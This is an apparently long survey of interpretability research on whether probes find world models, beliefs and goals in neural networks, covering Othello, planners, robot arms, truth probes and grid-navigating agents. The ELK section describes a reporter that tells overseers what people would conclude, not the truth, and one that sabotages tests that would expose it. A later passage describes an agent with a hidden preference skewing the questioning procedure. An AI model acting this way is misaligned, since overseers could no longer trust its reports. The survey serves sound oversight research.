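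The difference is the same as in design B of the two-exit agent. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Its colour is in effect the exclusive-or of two bits, whose disc it is and whose turn it is, so linear decoders cannot read it. But they can find the empty squares. About 47% of squares are occupied on average, so a probe that found every empty square and guessed the colours of the rest would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, which is close to the error rate of the linear probes in both studies. A probe with a hidden layer can compute an exclusive-or, and this is probably most of what the more powerful probes were doing in 2022.

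So the choice of target matters as much as the choice of decoder. The claim that the board is stored non-linearly was true for one set of labels and false for another, though both describe the same board. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, a neuron stores the squared distance between two objects, which makes it a non-linear record of distance. But gravity depends on the squared distance, so a network that computes gravity might not need the distance itself. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer.

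If researchers can keep changing the target until a linear probe succeeds, requiring the probe to be linear constrains them little, which is another reason why φ has to be simple. "Mine" and "yours" are clearly simple enough, because any player would understand them. Interventions also support them. To change a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 for no edit, and worked about as well as the earlier, much more elaborate edits. Erasing a disc by adding the direction for "empty" gave 0.02 errors.

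The controls in the 2023 study are less convincing. Its linear probe on an untrained network was wrong at least 63% of the time, compared with 38.2% for always guessing the most likely label for each square and turn. A well-fitted probe should not do much worse than a guess that ignores the activations, so the gap between the trained and untrained networks probably overstates what training achieved. The study also had no linear probe on the raw list of moves, which would have tested directly whether the network learned its world model. Part of that model may be easy to compute from the input, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a "mine" and "yours" probe works even on a network with a single layer.

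### Rules of thumb

A network could keep an accurate record of the board without having anything like the rules of Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when someone has just played on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, but it is not a rule of the game, because a disc played on A4 flips the discs next to it in the line only if they are the other colour and the disc at their far end is its own colour.

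To see how common such neurons are, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation from the board with a decision tree that asks at most four yes-or-no questions. In the layer with the most such neurons, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced the well-predicted neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed these neurons.

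They also tested particular rules. Different patterns, such as one along a diagonal or one along a row, can make the same move legal. They switched off the neurons associated with one pattern and checked whether the network still gave the move a reasonable probability. For squares away from the centre, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of positions where another pattern did. The tenfold difference shows that the neurons do roughly what the trees predict. But 7.7% is still small, so other parts of the network must contribute to the same predictions.

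The network also seems to work without the full board sometimes. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This was true even when they required only the squares that make the moves legal to be correct. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task.

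*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested which features of the board a network most readily carries over to a new task. It took a network trained on a million Othello games and trained it further to output the board. The network often recovered only enough of the board to work out the legal next moves, and tended to confuse boards that allow the same moves. A network can store a distinction without readily carrying it over to new tasks, so this result is consistent with the accurate probes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features, which makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network.

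A collection of rules of thumb can satisfy the definition of a world model, because the definition requires only that the network represent the board and that this representation affect its behaviour, however the network computes it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think a world model only partly explains the Othello network's behaviour. That seems fair, but someone who wants to predict the network's mistakes would also need to know the rules of thumb.

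### Planners and robot arms

Othello networks are small and do only one thing. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) looked for world models in Google's Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion weights, which they trained further to write plans. One task was to rearrange stacks of three to five blocks, and the other was to deliver packages by plane. They trained separate versions on random sequences of valid actions, on random sequences that never return to an earlier state, and on near-optimal plans from a conventional planning program. On new problems of the same size, about 99% of the plans were valid and reached the goal.

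Next, they stopped each plan at a random step and listed every possible next action, valid or not. Linear probes on the middle and upper layers distinguished valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly in every version. Probes for the state of the world always detected whether the robot arm was empty, but they were poor at identifying which block was on which, perhaps partly because most statements that one block is on another are false at any given time. Emami and colleagues call this partial recovery of a world model.

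Another decoder reads the model's output and ranks the possible actions by the probability the model gives them. It succeeds only if every valid action ranks above every invalid one. This worked for about 81% of test plans after training on random sequences, 29% after training on sequences without repeated states, and 9% after training on near-optimal plans. Training on near-optimal plans does not favor valid but pointless actions, so the resulting planner's output is a poor guide to which actions are valid. The ranking test is also strict, since one misplaced action counts as a failure, and its scores are not directly comparable with the probes' scores.

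Neither decoder's results predicted which planners would reach their goals with six to ten blocks. The version trained on random sequences had the best ranking score on familiar problems but reached no goals on these. The other two reached 53% and 59% of goals with six blocks, and almost none with ten. Linear probes for valid actions still worked well in all three versions. Emami and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so the planners may not use the information the probes found.

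Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, studied a network with seven billion weights that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. A probe for the present scene would show little, because the scene is in the input, so they probed for how the scene would change. The target was the difference between the network's initial encodings of the current image and of the image 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps later, averaged over the parts of the image. The data were 66,931 steps from 400 simulated episodes.

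The best probes explained between 9% and 18% of the variance in these changes after one step, depending on the set of tasks, and between 52% and 67% after 30 steps. They did better than probes that received only the encoding of the current image in every set of tasks and at every interval. Non-linear probes were never significantly better than linear ones. The comparison with the image encoding is a reasonable test of whether the model is learned, but it slightly favors the best probes, because 12 of the 16 received both the activations and the image encoding.

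A bigger problem is that the scene changes mostly because the arm moves. The activations presumably contain the next movement, or a plan for the next few. A probe could use these to predict that the arm will be further to the left, even if the network doesn't represent what would happen if the arm went right. Molinari and colleagues ran no interventions, which were impractical because they averaged over the image. Their results show that the activations help to predict the future, but a model of the robot's world should also cover actions that the robot does not take.

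### Extracting a world model by asking for goals

*General agents contain world models* uses this more demanding definition. A world model is an approximation of P, the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, for every combination of the three. The paper proves that one can recover such a model from the behaviour of any agent that is good enough at pursuing a wide enough range of goals. The theorem assumes that:

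- The environment has finitely many states, its probabilities never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The agent accepts goals as instructions. These include sequences of up to n sub-goals, as well as choices between such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

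If n is greater than 1, the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

To see how, suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. We give the agent an either-or goal. It must push the door 100 times, returning to it each time, and commit at the start to one of two outcomes, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. It succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs. If the door opens 70% of the time, a perfect agent will choose "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large, switching at about 70. So we can estimate how often the door opens by giving the agent this goal for every r from 0 to 100, finding the r where its choice changes, and dividing that r by 100. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the limit on its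 failures also limits how far off the switch can be.

The bound becomes tighter as the agent gets better or can follow longer goals. For a transition with probability ½ and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101, and about 0.0075 when n is 10,001. For rare events, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If the probability is 0.001 and n is 101, the bound is about 0.005. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense and contain almost no information about rare accidents.

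The decoder here is the questioning procedure. It takes the agent's policy as input, not its activations, so it works even when the weights are secret. It is the same for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions, and nobody trains it on labelled examples. Richens and colleagues point out that when a probe succeeds, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both. The questioning procedure contains no facts about the door, so any information about the door in its output must come from the agent, and the procedure would therefore pass Aaronson's waterfall test.

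The model it finds may not be a world model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. The theorem holds however the agent works internally, so a huge lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would count as containing a world model. The facts about the door would be spread over many entries, and only the questioner would put them together. The paper acknowledges that it proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

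The range of goals is essential. A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be perfect if it knows which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely, and its policy then contains no useful information about the probabilities. Doing well on every goal seems less important in practice. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

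*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they see only in part. But if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the probabilities, and then no questions could recover them. The paper also observes that the goals in the original proof test an agent's ability to find its way around less than its ability to tell which of two events is more likely.

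*World Models in Pieces* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent is competent. It proves that if an agent is not good enough at the goals in question, one can construct a false model of the world under which the same policy would count as good. An observer who assumed the agent was competent could then recover the false model. This matters for safety because the procedure relies on the agent to pursue whatever goal the questioner sets. If the agent secretly preferred the door to stay shut, its bets would reflect both that preference and what it had learned about the door, and an observer might not be able to separate the two from its choices alone.

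## When does a network hold a belief?

A probe may sort sentences into true and false using only a language model's activations without having found a belief. A belief must also guide what the model does, and the probe may be reading some other property that true sentences share. The labels are also a problem because they record what is true, and a model can believe something false. If a model has absorbed a popular myth from its training text, a probe for its beliefs should return "true" for the myth, while a perfect truth detector would return "false".

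In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling a decoded representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They developed these criteria after finding that two earlier kinds of probe failed.

### Probes that broke on "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They fed the statements to OPT-6.7B, a language model from Facebook, and trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict from its activations whether each statement was true. Each probe trained on five topics and did well when tested on the sixth, which suggested that the probes had found something more general than facts about particular topics.

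However, the statements contained no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and added sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Adding 550 negated statements about companies to the training data did not fix the problem.

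The truth of a sentence that may contain a negation is the exclusive-or of whether the underlying claim is true and whether the sentence negates it. If no training sentence contains a negation, a probe that reads only whether the underlying claim is true fits the data as well as one that reads the truth of the sentence, but it will be wrong about every negated sentence. Some of the probes scored below 50%, as they would if they partly read the underlying claim instead of the sentence's truth. The probes had hidden layers and could have computed an exclusive-or, but nothing in the original data required it, so restricting or enlarging the decoder family would not have helped much.

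Later probes have done better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that distinguished unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy, using the activations of one middle layer of Llama-3-8B. But negation is an easy confounder to remove. Others are harder to remove because researchers can label only settled claims, and settled truths also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by most Westerners. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe that detected either of these properties instead of truth could pass the usual tests. It would go wrong on disputed claims, where people most want to know what the model believes.

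### Consistency without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether in 2022. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". A probe gives the two statements probabilities q₁ and q₂, and training minimises a loss that *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) writes in the form

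(q₁ + q₂ − 1)² + min(q₁, q₂)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could reach zero loss by always outputting 0.5. The second term raises that probe's loss to 0.25, and a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 still has a loss of 0.16. The loss is zero only when the outputs are 1 and 0, so the method pushes the probe to extremes even if the model is unsure. At best, the method could find what the model believes outright, but not how confident the model is.

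Burns and colleagues often got accuracies above 80%, but only 62% on GPT-J, the one model they tested that was built like today's chatbots. Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA-30B with simple facts and their negations. The linear probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004, which means their answers were almost perfectly consistent, but their accuracy was between 53% and 56%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because consistency doesn't determine which of a probe's two answers means "true", so researchers count whichever reading scores better.

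Consistency failed to identify truth here because any labelling that gives opposite answers to the two statements in each pair has zero loss, and only one such labelling is the truth. Linear probes cannot produce every such labelling on a large set of pairs, but they can follow any suitable feature that the model stores linearly. Whether most Westerners believe a statement is one suitable feature, since people who believe a claim usually reject its negation. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* proposes training several probes on larger groups of related claims. This should exclude some of the false labellings, but others could still be consistent across the whole group.

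### What the four criteria demand

Accuracy requires the decoder to be right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. If the decoder outputs probabilities, they should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model's true beliefs should help to explain its success. Because a developer could fill the training data with falsehoods, they considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given that data, but they chose accuracy because it is easier to test. As a result, a decoder could perfectly read the beliefs of a model trained on falsehoods and still fail the criterion.

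To be coherent, the decoder's outputs should roughly obey logic or the probability axioms, and should not change when a sentence is reworded. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same answer as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The decoder must also work on combinations of sentences, so if it can read "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also read the two joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the decoder's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

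Uniformity restricts the decoder most directly, because it requires the same decoding scheme for every subject. If a model stored truth along one direction but reversed it for sentences about numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two schemes. They require a single scheme because a decoder is most useful on questions whose answers nobody knows, and people can trust it there only if it carries over from questions they can check. Early evidence was discouraging. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the truth direction seemed to differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

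Herrmann and Levinstein accept that what counts as uniform depends on the tools available. For example, the truth of complicated sentences seems to become readable at later layers than the truth of simple ones. A single direction at a single layer would then fail, but a method that predicted the right layer for each sentence would count as uniform. So an unchanged model could come to have belief-like representations because somebody invented a better decoder. That is reasonable as a standard for a measuring instrument, which is mostly what they want, but hard to accept as an account of whether the model had beliefs all along.

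The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on what the decoder reads as a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards what the decoder reads as false, the model should recommend something else. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. Changing a subject from singular to plural should change the verb, but the effect of changing a belief also depends on the model's goal. More true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would say different things.

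### Testing the criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes and controls. They probed a model's main stream of activations and the outputs of single attention heads. No criterion failed outright, though coherence was the weakest, with only moderate results across the models. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what models did. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. The findings for single heads were the most encouraging, and Mendozza and Søgaard think they fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief.

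These results are much better than those of the early probes, but two are less secure than they look. Training a probe on many subjects selects a direction that works for all of them, so uniformity is stronger evidence on subjects the probe has never seen. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that linear truth directions are reliable mainly when a model has to recall a fact, and that they broke down when judging a statement required the model to compute and store intermediate results. The directions also varied between layers and changed when the prompt asked the model to assess correctness.

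In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), pushing activations along a truth direction changed a model's labels in almost all cases, except in Qwen, where it did so reliably only for one kind of dataset. But a direction that only made the answer "true" more likely would also change the labels, so this result may not show belief. The umbrella test is more demanding because it measures effects on decisions that never mention truth. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that belief also requires stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that the models have such dispositions.

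It is also unclear what a probe's probabilities measure. A probe may be well calibrated, so that 70% of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true, without the model being 70% confident in them, because training penalised the probe, not the model, for bad probabilities. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats calibrated probe outputs as estimates of how well the activations support a claim, rather than as direct observations of the model's degrees of belief.

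### Beliefs with a known right answer

In some artificial settings, mathematics determines what a perfect observer should believe. In a hidden Markov process, for example, a system moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. It has three states, which we can call Zero, One and Random after the symbol that comes next. The observer's belief is a list of three probabilities, η, and each new symbol x changes it to

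η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

This formula applies Bayes' rule to a state that can change at each step. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x and moving to each state, for each starting state. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer assigns probability ⅓ to each state and then sees a 0. From state Zero, the process always emits a 0 and moves to One, which contributes ⅓ to One. From Random, it emits a 0 half the time and moves to Zero, which contributes ⅙ to Zero. From One, it never emits a 0. Dividing by the total of ½ gives ⅓ for Zero and ⅔ for One. Repeating this calculation for further symbols gives the following beliefs.

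| Symbols seen | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The observer starts in the middle. After a 0, the point moves to the edge between Zero and One, two-thirds of the way from Zero to One. If a 1 comes next, the point moves to the corner for Random. The observer can hold only seven different beliefs about this process, but other processes allow infinitely many, which can form a fractal.

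The first, fourth and fifth rows give the same prediction for the next symbol, but they are different beliefs because they lead to different predictions later. If the next symbol is 0, an observer who had seen 1, 0 knows that a 1 must follow, while one who had seen 0, 1 knows that another 0 must follow. A network that kept only its prediction for the next symbol would lose this information.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of two other processes, without showing them the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct belief.

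The map recovered the fractal pattern of beliefs for a three-state process from the 64 activations at the last layer, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs still worked well on the rest. The error fell as the network trained, and a map fitted after shuffling the beliefs among the inputs sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

The second process emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which predict the same next symbol. A linear map recovered these beliefs from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. The distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched the distances between the correct ones (R² = 0.95), and matched differences in the next prediction much less closely (R² = 0.31). However, the decoder read all the layers at once, which no single component of the network does.

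These experiments avoid the main weakness of truth probes because the researchers derived the target, a whole probability distribution, in advance. Even here, success with an unrestricted decoder would prove little, since the decoder could apply Bayes' rule itself. Linear recovery is also not guaranteed. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly, although a linear decoder cannot read its beliefs, just as it cannot read the exit in design B.

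Some of the coherence in the decoded probabilities can also come from the decoder. Because the correct probabilities always add up to 1, a least-squares fit with a constant term produces outputs that add up to 1 for any activations, even random numbers. That sum is therefore not evidence about the network, and the evidence has to come from the decoder's accuracy on new inputs. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these representations to carry out Bayesian updating.

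Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes at once and merged their outputs into a single symbol. Representing every possible joint belief about the processes would take 242 dimensions, while representing a separate belief about each takes 10. The activations ended up occupying about 10 dimensions, and linear regression recovered all five beliefs from them. When the processes were not independent, networks still learned separate beliefs first, even though this made them somewhat less accurate. A network's beliefs may therefore differ systematically from those of a perfect observer, and a decoder trained to output the perfect observer's beliefs could hide the difference.

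Ordinary language is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known one. While Google's Gemma 2 wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on about 100 million words and word fragments of this text. A linear map from the new transformer's activations explained 49% of the variance in the beliefs an ideal observer would hold about the direction. The map identified the correct direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

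Most of this success did not depend on knowing how the variable moves. A control network trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring still reached 41% on the same documents. The two networks did equally well before the first change of direction in each document, when knowledge of the ring is useless. The main network's extra eight points are the best evidence that it had learned the ring and used it to update.

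### The translator and the simulator

In a real system, nobody can compute the right belief in advance, and sometimes nobody can check it afterwards. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake picture in front of the camera. The predictor could forecast that picture only if it had somehow worked out that the thief would put it there.

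The developers therefore train a decoder, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. They use cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could pass this training:

- The direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator takes the forecast video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that answer.

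People are right on the training cases, so the translator and the simulator agree and have the same loss. If people had mislabeled some cases, the simulator would fit better. When a theft is too clever for people to detect, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". The "Most Westerners believe this" example was a simpler version of the same problem.

Since the data cannot distinguish the translator from the simulator, Christiano and colleagues consider restricting or penalising the reporter. The simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to look up a few facts, so a size limit might exclude the simulator. But the simulator's size depends only on the complexity of human reasoning, whereas the translator must grow with the gap between the predictor's concepts and ours. If the predictor reasons about atoms, the translator may need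 a very long definition of "diamond". Once the translator is larger than the simulator, any size limit that admits the translator also admits the simulator, and a preference for simple decoders wrongly selects the simulator.

A limit on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. It still fails if human reasoning about the training cases takes little computation to imitate. Another idea is to penalise reporters that depend on the forecast video, which the predictor computes last. But a thief might disable the camera first and decide later whether to steal the diamond. People's beliefs about the diamond are then settled before its fate is, so a reporter trained to finish early can report those beliefs instead of the truth.

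Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising any reporter that works with many different predictors. A simulator would do so because it needs only the video. However, a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking whether it is attached to the predictor it expects and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises a similar objection to proposals that test whether a reporter is useful for predicting people. The simulator might be scrambled so that it does badly on those tests.

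These are worst cases, and none shows that ordinary training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. They also doubt some of their own counterexamples, especially the one against checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations.

Still, the simulator is a difficult case for the four criteria. It would be accurate wherever people can check, fairly coherent, and uniform across subjects. A language model trained on human writing could also use it, because what people believe is an excellent guide to what they will write next. To distinguish the simulator from the model's own belief, researchers would need cases in which people are wrong and the model's behaviour depends on its having the right answer.

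## Do the activations of language-model agents encode their goals?

A decoder that reads "north exit" from an agent's activations may have found only a fact about the building, because an agent told to avoid that exit would also need to represent it. Abel and Ho hold that goals control behaviour and combine with other goals and with new knowledge. If so, changing a decoded goal should change where the agent goes, and an agent that finds a corridor blocked should take another route to the same place.

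The requirement that goals combine also helps distinguish a goal from a planned route. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat wants the same big piece of cheese in two situations, along with a small blue piece in one and a small pink piece in the other. A rat with both goals should collect both small pieces on its way to the big one. But if we average the two routes, the rat may walk straight to the big piece and miss the small ones. So if combining two decoded states produces an average of two routes, the states were probably routes, not goals.

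### Maps and plans in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues looked for goals in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square and G for the goal. It reasoned in words before choosing one of four moves. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

The agent mostly behaved as one would expect of something with a goal. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest route, and on the largest 78.7% did. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the grid contained a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The agent therefore seems to act partly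 out of habit.

Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's map of the grid from activations recorded at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They trained a probe to predict what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. Applying the probe to every square produces a map. On 11 by 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer got 75.7% of squares right and a linear probe got 39.1%. The maps were blurry, with several squares around the true goal also labelled "goal". Still, the probe's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

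Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but their linear probe could hardly have drawn a correct map in any case. Its score for "goal" on the square at (x, y) is

s = w·h + u₁x + u₂y + b

where h is the list of activations and the other letters are numbers the probe learned. The term w·h is the same for every square of a grid, so the activations cannot raise the score on one square more than on another. This would be true even if one neuron stored the goal's row and another its column. Dimofte and colleagues, who used the same design in their later study of this model, acknowledge that such a probe cannot adapt its reading to the square in question.

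Linear probes did well when the target was a single quantity. Using activations from before the reasoning, they explained 42% of the variance in the length of the shortest route, compared with 40% for probes with a hidden layer. Dimofte and colleagues also used activations from selected points in the reasoning to predict whether the goal was to the left or right of the agent. Linear probes scored 0.884 and probes with a hidden layer scored 0.927, where guessing scores 0.5. However, an agent whose goal is on the left will often move left, so these probes may have picked up the agent's next move rather than the goal's location.

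Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the agent's wrong moves on the true grid were right on the grid decoded from its activations. On average, 57.9% were. The researchers infer that many failures came from a faulty picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

The reverse figure, given in an appendix, weakens this inference. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid at the smallest size and 61.1% at the largest. Together with the error rates, these figures imply that on the smallest grids about 1.3% of all moves were right only on the decoded map and about 8.6% were right only on the true grid. On the largest grids, both figures were about 13%. If the agent believed the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the true grid does, but it never clearly did. Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking a single best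 square for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid, but allowing more candidates also makes any move more likely to count as right.

Other decoders tried to read the agent's next ten moves. These were small transformers that output all ten moves at once, so that later guesses could not build on earlier ones. Their results depended on both their size and where they read:

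| Decoder | First move, before reasoning | First move, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 45.5% | 50.6% |
| Two layers | 41.5% | 66.5% |

A four-layer decoder did not consistently beat the smaller ones. Arghal and colleagues argue that the largest decoder should have done best if the decoders had been solving the maze themselves. The result is some evidence that they weren't, but large decoders also need more data, and these had only 3,000 runs to train on.

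Evidence of longer plans is weak. The two-layer decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases before the agent reasoned, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But routes contain straight stretches, so a decoder could get some of these sequences right by reading only the first move and repeating it. If it read the first move with 41.5% accuracy and each move repeated the previous one 60% of the time, it would get all five right in about 5% of cases.

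Finally, they made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in where the agent or the goal was, and so in the correct move, and copied activations from the run on one grid to the run on the other. They tried three layers, one at a time, and several positions in the text, including those where the probes had decoded the maps and plans. None of the 456 attempts changed the agent's move. Copying all layers at once did change it, but only at the grid's own symbols or just before the answer. At the grid's symbols, this is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid, because later positions get information about the grid only through those activations.

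Arghal and colleagues think the relevant information is spread over many layers. Alternatively, the model may not need the copy of the map at the end of the prompt, since it can look back at the grid itself. Either way, nobody has yet shown that the decoded maps control the agent's behaviour.

### Reading the map or reconstructing it

The whole grid is in the prompt. By the injectivity argument, an unrestricted decoder could rebuild it from the activations even if the model did nothing useful with it. Several controls would help to establish how much of the map comes from the model:

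| Control | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Give the probe only the coordinates and the grid's size | How much of the map follows from regularities such as outer walls |
| Probe an untrained copy of the network | How much the probe can rebuild from a scrambled prompt |
| Give the symbols random labels | How much the probe can memorise |
| Swap decoded maps between grids | How often a wrong move looks right by luck |
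| Keep the grid and change the instruction | Whether the probe reads the goal or just the square marked G |

The paper and its appendices report none of these. The first could matter a great deal, because accuracy over all squares is not very informative. In an open 11 by 11 grid with walls around the edge, someone who guessed "wall" for the edge and "open" for the rest would get 119 of the 121 squares right. That score is not directly comparable with the probe's 75.7%, because the probe trained on equal numbers of each label and so overuses the rare ones.

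For goals, the last control is the most important. In every grid, the agent's task was to reach G, so the marked square was always the goal. An experimenter could tell the agent to avoid G, or mark two squares and vary which one it should reach. A state that changed with the instruction would be a candidate for the goal, and one that didn't would be part of the map.

A text baseline proved useful in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which probes language-model agents just before they either ask the user a question or act. The probes predicted their choice almost perfectly, scoring about 1.0. But a baseline using only features of the prompt, such as its words and the number of distractors, scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on Qwen, one of the model families tested. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on interventions.

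### Rhymes planned in advance

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied planning in ordinary text using both a negative control and interventions. They had models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families complete rhyming couplets. If the first line ended in "fright", a model might end the second with "night". They used linear probes to try to predict that final word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

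As a negative control, Ma and Rui trained the same kind of probe on general text. When predicting eight words or word fragments ahead, it did about as well as a guess based on how common each word is. The rhyme probes did far better, although the rhyming word also came about eight places after the line break on average. So this kind of probe cannot predict that far ahead in just any text. But Ma and Rui acknowledge that the control does not rule out another explanation, which is that the activations at the line break contain only a trace of "fright", from which a probe could learn to guess "night".

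Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at layer 33 produced the other rhyme 63% of the time (uncertainty range 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts). In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it had almost no effect at any layer, even though probes could read the rhyme at the line break. These models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, and replacing that word's activations did change the rhyme.

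They then traced Gemma's rhyme to a few components. When they replaced the outputs of five attention heads at the line break with outputs carrying information from the other couplet's last word, Gemma produced the other rhyme 57% of the time.

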